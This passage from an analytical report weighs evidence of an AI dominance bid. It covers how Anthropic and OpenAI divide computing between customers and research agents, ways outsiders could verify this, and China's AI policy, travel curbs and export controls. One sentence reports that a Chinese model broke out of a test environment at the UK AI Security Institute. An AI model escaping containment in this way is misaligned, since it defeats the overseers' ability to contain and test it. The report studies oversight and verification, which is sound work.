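Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because a company that misstates its accounts in a prospectus risks lawsuits and prosecution. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of a planned sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the filing to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 44 per cent of computing costs in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later. The table also gives the maximum share for free users.

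| Company and period | Serving users | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 26% | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 49% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 34% | at least 66% |

In one year, Anthropic's computing spending shifted towards internal use by most of the amount an analyst might fear, and ordinary business explains the shift. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that total computing costs nearly quadrupled, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, which left far more money for research. OpenAI shifted the other way, with the share going to users roughly doubling. Two companies over two years are too few for a reliable base rate, but changes of this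 size evidently happen without a bid for dominance.

The share of computing used for research is also a poor guide to the pace of research, which depends on the amount of computing. Research took a much smaller share of OpenAI's computing in 2025 than in 2024, but Epoch AI puts the company's projected 2025 spending on research computing at about $9 billion, nearly double the year before.

### Anthropic's research agents

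By the summer of 2026, agents were doing much of Anthropic's research. The company announced in September that about 30,000 agents had been working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. It also rated AI's role in its work on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

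Anthropic measured this itself, from Slack messages and other internal records, and outsiders cannot check the result. One reason for caution is that in May METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI automated all of it, so the absence of full autonomy is not very reassuring.

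METR later investigated Anthropic with much deeper access. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that research done by AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This supports Anthropic's claim that the agents do useful research. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

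None of these figures gives the number of chips involved. A group of chips can run many agents at once, and an agent waiting for an experiment to finish uses little computing. Anthropic seems to keep the records an analyst would need, so it could presumably publish how much computing its agents use. It reported that about 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of July went on safety work. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* adds that when computing served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

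### The AI 2027 forecast

The scenario AI 2027 came with a forecast of how a leading laboratory would divide its computing power. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) calls this division a best guess and assumes in the last column that the laboratory is racing a rival.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Artificial training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
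| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean's forecasts of the share of computing power used by customers have a mixed record so far. The forecast of 28 per cent for 2026 is consistent with Anthropic's accounts, but OpenAI's users took about half in 2025, when Dean expected 30 per cent.

The row for experiments is harder to use. Dean puts them at 4 per cent in 2024, but by Epoch AI's figures OpenAI used about two-thirds of its computing that year for research other than the final training of released models. The categories differ, because Dean counts artificial data separately and treats unreleased attempts at large models as training. Even so, an analyst waiting for experiments to pass 35 per cent might find they had done so before the forecast began.

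Dean's reasoning about agents is more useful than the percentages. In the forecast, running agents takes only 6 per cent of the company's chips even at the end of 2027, because more agents would produce more ideas than the company had chips to test. If that is right, a bid for dominance would show up mainly as more experiments, which every laboratory runs. The computing that serves customers could still grow. Its share falls to 13 per cent in the forecast, but the company grows so fast that the amount rises from the equivalent of 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 2 million.

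### What outsiders can observe

| Observation | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Roughly how many chips are running | What they are running |
| Satellite images and building permits | A data centre's size and opening date | Who uses it, and for what |
| Chip purchases and leases | Future capacity | How the laboratory will divide it |
| Limits on customers' use | Demand exceeds the chips assigned to customers | Whether the laboratory could assign more |
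| Prices | Whether customers benefit from cheaper serving | Where the savings go if they do not |
| Delayed products | Something held up a release | Whether it was chips, safety or poor results |
| Company accounts | The cost of serving against total computing | How much of the remainder runs agents |
| Staff accounts | Which work gets priority | Whether one team's experience is typical |

OpenAI has disclosed more about its computing power than any other frontier laboratory. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. For other laboratories, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes a method that combines company disclosures, spending, press reports and its own analysis of data centres. The resulting estimates are uncertain.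 The range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, largely because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses. Google could have moved several hundred thousand chips to DeepMind without taking DeepMind's total outside that range.

Satellite images of a data centre can rule out a training run larger than the building could hold, but they cannot show that a run took place. Epoch AI used images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, to help estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for three to five and a half months.

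Hourly power data might reveal more than totals. Customers presumably send fewer requests at night, so a site that serves them should draw less power then, while AI agents can work around the clock. If a site's nightly dip disappeared, its operator might have moved the chips to internal work. But a sensible company would fill the quiet hours with its own experiments anyway, and few outsiders could obtain the data.

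Chip orders mostly show ambition. Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Tom's Hardware, on terms that run as late as 2036. Chip counts can also be a misleading measure of what a laboratory can achieve, as American observers saw with DeepSeek's efficient models in early 2025.

The price of renting chips is a more indirect sign. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that the price might be rising, as it should if research methods were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. But growing sales would also push the price up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply (*Our latest work*).

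### A shift that customers would not notice

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips. It uses 40,000 to serve customers, 55,000 for training and experiments, and 5,000 to run research agents. Its engineers then make serving twice as efficient. Customers get the same service from 20,000 chips, and the laboratory gives the other 20,000 to its agents.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | 40,000 | 20,000 |
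| Customer requests answered (before = 100) | 100 | 100 |
| Chips for training and experiments | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Chips running research agents | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Work done by agents (before = 100) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total power | Same | Same |

Customers' share of the chips has fallen from 40 to 20 per cent without their noticing. The agents do ten times as much work, because five times as many chips run them and each chip does twice as much. The efficiency gain should apply to agents too, since running them is the same kind of computing as serving customers. Research could go much faster, but not ten times faster, because the agents still have only 55,000 chips for training and experiments.

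Growth would make the shift even harder to see. If the laboratory doubled its chips to 200,000 in the same year, a 20 per cent share would still be 40,000 chips, and customers would get twice as much service as before.

The company's accounts would give the best chance of noticing this. In the scenario without growth, the cost of serving customers would halve while revenue stayed level. A rival that had made the same improvement would probably cut its prices or relax its limits. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. A laboratory that passed on none of its savings while its rivals passed on theirs would be keeping the gain, though perhaps only as profit.

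### Innocent reasons for the same shift

A laboratory about to launch a popular model might hold back chips to serve the first rush of customers. That should last weeks and end with the launch. A large training run can tie up chips for months, as GPT-4.5's did. It normally ends with a new model, but some runs fail, and the company may not announce the failure.

A chip shortage lasts longer. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available computing power. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that the company struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. Analysts therefore cannot rule out a shortage at one laboratory just because its rivals have plenty of chips.

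More productive research is the most troublesome explanation because its effect may be permanent. If better agents get more research out of each chip, a company that wants only profit will move chips to research and leave them there. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company trying to make money and a state trying to compound a lead would then make much the same choice.

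Customer demand might also stop growing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the spring of 2026, to $11.6 billion, but rose only about 45 per cent over the summer, to $16.8 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. If so, chips would become available for research without the company turning customers away. An analyst could recognise this case by discounts and looser usage limits.

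### What verification would add

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that most public evidence about automated research comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that companies and others could track, including capital's share of spending on AI research. If AI agents replaced researchers, this share should rise as money moved from salaries to computing. Several years of such figures from several companies would give analysts a much better base rate, though a company with something to hide could falsify its figures.

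Records kept by the chips would be harder to falsify. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of the run. This would help inspectors distinguish training from serving, but it would help less in distinguishing the company's own agents from its customers, since both use a finished model. For that, inspectors would have to compare the chips' records with the company's customer bills, and any unbilled work would be either free use or internal use.

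Inspectors with regular access could do this, and so could evaluators with the employee-level access that Amodei proposed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to admit such evaluators from several organisations. Their findings would help a foreign government only if the company let them publish, and the redactions in METR's report suggest that the most relevant passages might be left out.

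Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal why a company keeps computing power for internal use, which chip records don't show. Researchers who have to queue for chips to run their experiments know when chips become plentiful or scarce, and their managers tell them why.

### Refused revenue

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, yet at least 66 per cent of its computing went on training, research and internal use. It gave up a lot of income, since each dollar spent on serving paying customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. This was close to turning away paying customers to keep chips for its own research, which might seem suspicious. Commercial advantage still explains the choice, because a company that stopped improving its models would soon lose its customers to competitors.

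Refusing revenue is more informative if it continues after the supply of chips recovers. Falling rental prices, looser limits at rival laboratories and the arrival of contracted chips would together show that supply had recovered. A profit-seeking company should then sell more. If it still turned customers away for perhaps a year, without launching a model or finishing a large training run, temporary causes would no longer explain the refusal. Cheaper research still could, but it too would eventually have to pay for itself.

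Anthropic's contracts make that pressure unusually strong. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. The company had about $131 billion available, according to Mowshowitz, so it could refuse customers for a while. If it did so for years and still paid its bills, an analyst should find out where the money came from. If a government was quietly covering the losses, that would be much stronger evidence of a bid for dominance than any change in how Anthropic divides its chips.

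Chips that laboratories rent to one another are easier to track. SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting chips to a rival is mildly reassuring, since a developer racing for a permanent lead would want them for itself. Either side can end the Anthropic deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in January and March 2027. If SpaceXAI took the chips back, outsiders would probably hear of it, but it might have done so because another customer would pay more.

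### Rating

| Indication | Probability if there is a bid | Probability under the strongest benign explanation | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory moves a large share of its chips from customers to internal use | High | High (commercial advantage) | Low |
| A laboratory keeps turning customers away for a year after chip supply recovers, with no launch or large training run | Medium | Low (commercial advantage) | Medium |
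| A developer takes back chips that it rents to rivals | Medium | Medium (commercial advantage) | High |

A company is about as likely to shift computing power to internal use during ordinary AI progress as during a bid for dominance, so seeing such a shift does little to distinguish the two. Not seeing one is little reassurance, because outsiders would seldom notice it.

The earlier values for "medium" and "low" give persistent refusal of revenue a ratio of 5, which would raise the estimate to about 9 per cent. This sign overlaps with another, in which a developer forgoes revenue from a model that testers judge safe, so an analyst who saw both at one laboratory should count them once. Nobody could apply the test for persistent refusal in early December 2026, because the chip shortage had not clearly ended.

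## Reading China's AI programme, 2025–2026

The American cases depended on models that companies withheld and chips they kept for themselves. China's leading developers have far fewer chips, and they have released most of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Meanwhile, the Chinese government has made it harder for the people who build these models to leave the country.

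Most public evidence fits a government that wants AI used throughout the economy and several companies that want to build AGI. It contains no clear sign of a bid for dominance. But the government took more control of researchers and models in the second half of 2026, and outsiders can see very little of what the armed forces are doing.

### State plans and the word for AGI

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called AI Plus, which set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, makes AI Plus a priority. Daniel Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the Five-Year Plan also lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion.

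Specialists disagree about whether the government also wants AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a US House committee that the government does not, and that Chinese policymakers want to exploit AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. A Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said that some people in China are interested in AGI but that the idea does not drive party policy or most investment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*.

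The researcher Matthew Johnson takes the opposite view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025). He argues that Beijing pursues research breakthroughs and adoption together, and that each supports the other. He points to local AGI initiatives dating back to 2020 and to AGI-linked targets in AI Plus.

Much of this dispute is about translation. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". An official promoting factory chatbots would use it, and so would one planning a machine that could outthink people. Finding the phrase in a policy document therefore has a likelihood ratio near one, and counting more documents doesn't help distinguish the two aims.

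State spending is slightly better evidence. Beijing has two national institutes that openly aim to reach AGI, according to SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes state-funded institutes that hope to reach AGI by giving AI a body, such as a robot, so it can learn from the physical world. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the study, concludes that China has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI even though it leads the United States in spreading AI through society.

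Parts of the Chinese state openly fund AGI research at institutes with different theories, as a government would if it wanted a stake in whichever approach succeeded. A state that had decided to bid for dominance would presumably choose one approach and stop publicising it.

### Founders and soldiers

Chinese founders talk about AGI more freely than officials do. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." The chief executive of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) has said that his company exists to explore what AGI is. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) treats Liang and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's head, as exceptions in an industry more concerned with efficiency and adoption. American founders constantly say the same things, partly because it attracts good researchers, and a founder's ambition does not establish that the government shares it.

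*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) is harder to dismiss. It filled a page of *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, on 21 January 2025. Both authors belong to the National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and designed the armed forces' first large computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI would speed up science itself as well as improve existing weapons, and warn that it could favour the attacker so strongly that striking first would become the best defence. They mostly use the English abbreviation "AGI", which avoids the problem of translation.

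The article shows that some senior military thinkers in China take the idea of a decisive AI advantage seriously. But it also questions whether people could control such a system, and it ends by urging readers to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI. An officer who feared an American bid would write much the same thing as one recommending a Chinese bid.

The article's English translator found no visible follow-up. Military writers in 2025 and 2026 mostly discussed practical matters, such as procurement and how to use DeepSeek's models. The lack of follow-up gives little reason to think the subject had become secret, because Flyorov noticed a gap in a busy field, and here there was only one newspaper article.

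The larger difficulty is that outsiders cannot check. In June 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, found little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top, but he acknowledged that he had no view into the defence sector.

### Open weights and scarce chips

Open release is the best public evidence against a bid for dominance. A developer that publishes its weights lets every rival run the model, study its design and build on it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese companies have given up revenue by releasing models openly, in return for trust and users around the world. Open release is also official policy. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports on an AI conference in Shanghai, discusses Xi Jinping's case for an open AI strategy.

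Open release is weaker evidence against a Chinese bid for dominance when China is behind, because it gives up much less than it would if China were ahead. Chinese models tend to trail American ones by months, as AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* observes, so publishing one gives OpenAI or Anthropic few new capabilities. Developers also withhold their training data and the code that prepares it. A company short of chips has a practical reason to publish weights, because users then run the model on their own machines.

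If half of all states making a bid for dominance would let their laboratories go on publishing such models, and nine in ten states not making one would, the likelihood ratio is about 0.56. That lowers an initial 2 per cent probability of a bid to about 1.1 per cent. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and still published its weights, the evidence against a bid would be much stronger.

The shortage of chips is severe. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs up to October 2026 used about 2 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Chinese chipmakers hold 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, but their chips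 have not closed the gap.

Some Chinese developers rent foreign chips in data centres abroad, and the US government moved to restrict this on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere will need an American licence to give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

China's shortage of chips does not rule out a bid for dominance. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 despite poor odds, and a government that believed an American lead would soon become permanent might try for AGI because it was behind.

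The way China allocates its chips is more informative. Because it has so few, a government making a bid would have to take chips from companies that serve customers and give them to one research effort, as the Chinese leadership does in the scenario AI 2027. Those companies and their customers would notice. Instead, outsiders see at least seven competing developers, each training its own models and selling them cheaply. The state does intervene. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. But that order made the shortage worse to help Chinese chipmakers, which is industrial policy and an odd choice for a government trying to move quickly.

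Because of the shortage, the dispersal of chips is better evidence against a bid in China than it would be in the United States. A Chinese laboratory probably could not join a bid with the chips it already has, whereas an American one could.

### What changed in 2026

The government tightened its hold on people first and on models later.

| Date | Step | Most obvious benign explanation |
|---|---|---|
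| March 2025 | Officials advise AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States | Precaution |
| By April 2026 | Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed for the first time | Commercial advantage |
| May 2026 | Press reports that leading AI staff at private companies need approval to travel abroad | Precaution |
| Summer 2026 | The commerce ministry discusses limits on foreign access with developers | Industrial policy |
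| 15 September 2026 | New rules allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security" | Precaution |
| Late September 2026 | Some AI and chip executives' families need approval too | Precaution |
| 16 October 2026 | Two ministries propose export controls on AI models and require companies to register some transfers at once | Industrial policy |
| November 2026 | Tencent and Moonshot release models with weaker cyberattack skills; Alibaba withholds the weights of its newest flagship | Precaution |

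The October proposal matters most for open release. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A model would need a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or it ranked among the world's top ten on certain measures. No Chinese model is known to have reached the computing threshold, which is about five times the largest run so far. Four Chinese models have passed the size threshold.

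The details of the proposal suggest that China would keep giving foreigners access to its models, although a foreign analyst could read it as the start of hoarding. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the proposal, reports the ministry's statement that companies may still export the great majority of AI technology freely. The ministry also plans automatic licences for open-source releases. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and cloud services. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* quotes a Beijing consultant who says the leadership wants to keep research and intellectual property at home and sell access abroad, which is roughly OpenAI's business model.

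The same list covers solar cells and biomedicine, and China has been adding to it since 2001. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes other controls from the same week on drones, dredgers and tunnel-boring machines. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state newspaper's account, calls the change a routine update that protects national security and will not impede exchange. A government hiding a bid for dominance would say the same, but China is restricting AI alongside technologies such as dredgers that would not help it dominate the world, which supports the official account.

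The Biden administration had written a similar rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which used the same computing threshold to control exports of model weights. The US government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A Chinese analyst who took that rule as proof of an American bid for dominance would have been mistaken, and an American analyst could now make the same mistake about China.

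Still, the registration requirement is new. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that made companies register exports during the consultation. Companies must report unfinished transfers, and the form leaves them to judge whether some releases without a contract count. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off open models but is not doing so. The power to stop releases would be useful in either a bid for dominance or a trade dispute.

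*Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a newsletter article from the summer, gives reason to doubt that Alibaba's decision to withhold its newest weights was an early result of the proposal. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, while DeepSeek and Moonshot went on publishing theirs, which suggests that Alibaba's decision was company strategy. Safety concerns are a better-supported explanation for the cuts to cyberattack skills. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute.

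The proposal was still a draft in the second half of November, and The Standard's source expected the government to adopt it by the end of the year. An analyst should check whether the final version keeps the automatic licences for open-source releases and the exemption for services. Beijing could plausibly end open release for innocent reasons, such as fear of misuse. If it also stopped foreigners from paying to use harmless models on Chinese servers, it would give up money and influence for no obvious commercial or safety reason.

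### A travel ban in two countries

China's travel limits on AI staff would alarm most Western readers more than an export list. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that startup founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before going abroad. In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the requirement also covered some spouses and children, even for short trips. Both newspapers carried Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on people who asked for anonymity, so an analyst should count the two articles as one source.

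Beijing has for years restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies, and has placed similar restrictions on their families. State companies often hold their executives' passports. Extending these controls to private companies was unusual, but it followed existing practice once officials decided that AI mattered to the state. Officials also had a recent reason in Meta's December 2025 agreement to buy Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. Beijing later forced the two companies to undo the deal.

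Suppose an analyst thinks a Chinese government would have a 90 per cent chance of imposing such limits if it were making a bid for dominance, and a 75 per cent chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so seeing the limits would raise an estimate of 2 per cent that a bid is under way to about 2.4 per cent.

Suppose Washington required engineers at Google and Anthropic to get permission before going on holiday. American officials restrict the travel of some people with secret clearances, but not of private employees in general, and the companies would go to court. An analyst might put the chance of such a rule at 30 per cent if there was a bid and 1 per cent if there wasn't. The ratio would be 30, which would raise the same starting estimate to 38 per cent.

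The two rules could have identical wording, but the two governments differ in how often they take such measures anyway, as they do with placing government representatives on company boards.

Chinese researchers at home still publish models and describe how they trained them, which adds a little evidence. A government that lets its engineers publish but not travel seems mainly afraid of losing them and their unpublished know-how. If leading researchers at several companies lost permission to travel and also stopped publishing, this would resemble the joint disappearance that Peierls looked for in German lecture lists.

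### Stokes's mixture and how to test it

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, examines how AGI might change the rivalry between the United States and China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers four interpretations of China's AI activity to judge whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. He concludes that the truth is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

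This seems right, but it is hard to use for warning. A mixture fits almost anything China might do next, so no single observation could show that it was wrong. An analyst has to work out what each part of the mixture predicts on its own. The table does this for four recurring readings, taken from the wider debate about China rather than from Stokes.

| Reading | What an analyst should expect to see | What would count against it |
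|---|---|---|
| The state wants adoption | Targets and subsidies for using AI; chips spread among many companies | Officials take chips from services that businesses rely on and give them to research |
| Companies want AGI and the state lets them try | Founders talk of AGI, raise their own money and compete for chips | Officials set research goals or pay for training runs that no company would fund |
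| The state wants AGI | Growing attention from top leaders; protected funds and chips for the research | Leaders leave the research short of chips for years while spending on other things |
| The party wants AI for control and rivalry | Political rules for models; military use of civilian AI; pressure on countries that depend on it | Companies refuse military requests and suffer no penalty |

The evidence for adoption is strong, and for company ambition nearly as strong. The case that the state itself wants AGI is weaker. The institutes and the *PLA Daily* article support it, but Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 without mentioning AGI, and research has remained short of chips. Plenty of evidence shows that the party wants AI for control and for competing with rivals.

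A bid for dominance would require the last two readings both to be true: Beijing would have to want AGI, and want it in order to gain lasting power over its rivals. The evidence for each comes from different people and programmes. The officials who write rules for chatbots are not known to be planning for AGI, nor are the institutes that study AGI known to be seeking power over rivals. A body that combined the two aims, such as a military command with its own frontier training programme, would be stronger evidence of a bid for dominance than any number of new targets.

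At a CNAS event, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University raised another objection to the idea that Beijing believes AGI would be decisive. He said that if he were Xi and listened to the American laboratories, he would find even a narrow American lead nearly intolerable. In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) takes his point as a sign of how differently the two capitals think about AI. The lack of visible alarm in Beijing is some evidence that Chinese leaders do not share Silicon Valley's expectations, but they might be alarmed in private or think they can always catch up within months.

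Stokes advises the US government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. Inputs are most useful for ruling out possibilities, since China could hardly train a much larger model without the necessary chips. He also points out that building AGI would not automatically let a state dominate others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. He adds that AGI might arrive without a clearly observable moment.

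### Remler's harsher reading

Remler, Stokes's colleague, is much less reassuring. He argues that the Communist Party treats AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition, and that this matters more than whether it has an AGI programme. A 2017 law requires every organisation and citizen to assist the intelligence services. A policy called military-civil fusion is meant to give the armed forces the benefit of commercial breakthroughs. Remler accepts that friction slows this in practice, but no company has the legal basis or political room to refuse.

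Warning signs drawn up with America in mind need an important correction for China. The US government would probably have to do something visible to take charge of a laboratory, such as passing a law or replacing its managers, whereas Beijing could just ask the laboratory to work for it. The absence of a visible takeover is therefore good evidence that an American laboratory is not under state control, but rather poor evidence in China, where a company might be working for the state with its name, products and founder unchanged.

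He also reverses the case for open release, arguing that cheap Chinese models create dependence abroad, carry the party's censorship with them, and give Chinese intelligence more ways into foreign systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This is partly persuasive, since a country that built its public services on Chinese models would hesitate to offend Beijing. But that leverage is limited. Once a model is on someone else's server, its maker cannot take it back and the user can modify or replace it, so Beijing could threaten only to withhold the next version.

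If a warning analyst adopted this argument and counted both publishing models and the October proposal to restrict them as signs of hostile intent, nothing Chinese companies do with their weights could count as reassurance. The Stasi made the same error with soldiers' travel. Remler does not make it, because he is assessing what Chinese AI can do to the United States and does not claim to have detected a bid for dominance.

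Most of his evidence about the party is also old. The intelligence law, military-civil fusion and the ambition to lead the world in AI all date from about 2017, and the party would treat batteries or shipbuilding similarly. These facts should raise the analyst's starting estimate for China, but counting them again whenever a new plan or travel rule appears would repeat the CIA's mistake with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

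### The Two Moonshots exercise

The RAND Corporation used a crisis exercise to test what American officials would do if the evidence were much clearer. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario, called Two Moonshots. In each run, a simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion, and the participants had to recommend a course of action to the president.

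They began with an intelligence report that the Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

Participants wanted to know whether the technical claims were true. China's 12-month schedule assumed that AGI was close, and the American company said it had arrived, but none of them could readily check either claim. Participants also asked what was holding the laboratories back, and often suggested more capital, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. They asked how exactly the United States would be worse off if China reached AGI first, and whether the winner would keep its advantage.

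Their advice differed mainly over that last point. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if moving fast enough meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took some options that could destabilise relations with China more seriously. Those who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Others thought the technology itself was the greater danger and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

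Participants who accepted the same facts about China still gave opposite advice because they disagreed about what AGI would do. None of these disagreements was about whether the intelligence report was right, so better warning would not have settled the argument.

The exercise also spared participants the analyst's hardest problem, which is finding out what a leadership has decided. They learned the party's decision from the report, whereas American intelligence did not know Putin's until days before the invasion. Even so, they learned only that China wanted AGI, not why. The sum is less alarming than it sounds, because four American technology companies had announced more than three times as much AI spending for 2026 alone ($650 billion, according to Brookings). A sceptical participant might also have asked where China would get the chips, since money alone would not buy them.

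Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of these exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". By the time he wrote, RAND had run 52 of them, each lasting about two hours, using nine scenarios. The exercises can reveal which facts decision-makers would ask for and lack, and which beliefs drive their advice. An intelligence service could use both to decide what to collect. The exercises cannot show how likely such a Chinese programme is, because the designers wrote it into the scenario. They also do not show what officials would do with weeks to think, careers at stake and a rival responding to their moves.

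### Rating

| Indication | Probability if there is a bid | Probability under the strongest benign explanation | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state plans give AI the highest priority | High | High (industrial policy) | High |
| Chinese military writers discuss AGI as a decisive weapon | High | High (precaution) | Medium |
| Leading AI staff at private companies need permission to travel: China | High | High (precaution) | Medium |
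| The same rule in the United States | Low | Very low (precaution) | High |
| Chinese developers all stop publishing weights | High | Medium (precaution) | High |
| Beijing also stops selling foreigners access to harmless new models | Medium | Low (industrial policy) | High |
| Beijing takes scarce chips from competing companies for one research project | High | Low (shortage) | Medium |

With the values used before, an end to open release would raise an estimate of 2 per cent only to between 3 and 4 per cent. Closing commercial access as well would raise the original 2 per cent to about 9, and a forced concentration of chips would raise it to about 16. But a government short of chips might also pool them to keep hospitals and factories supplied, so the analyst would need to know why they were being pooled.

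By late November 2026 China had shown the first three signs in the table. These signs barely raise the estimated likelihood of a bid for dominance, and the continued open release of models by several companies slightly lowers it.

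## Acting on a warning: the sabotage proposal and its critics

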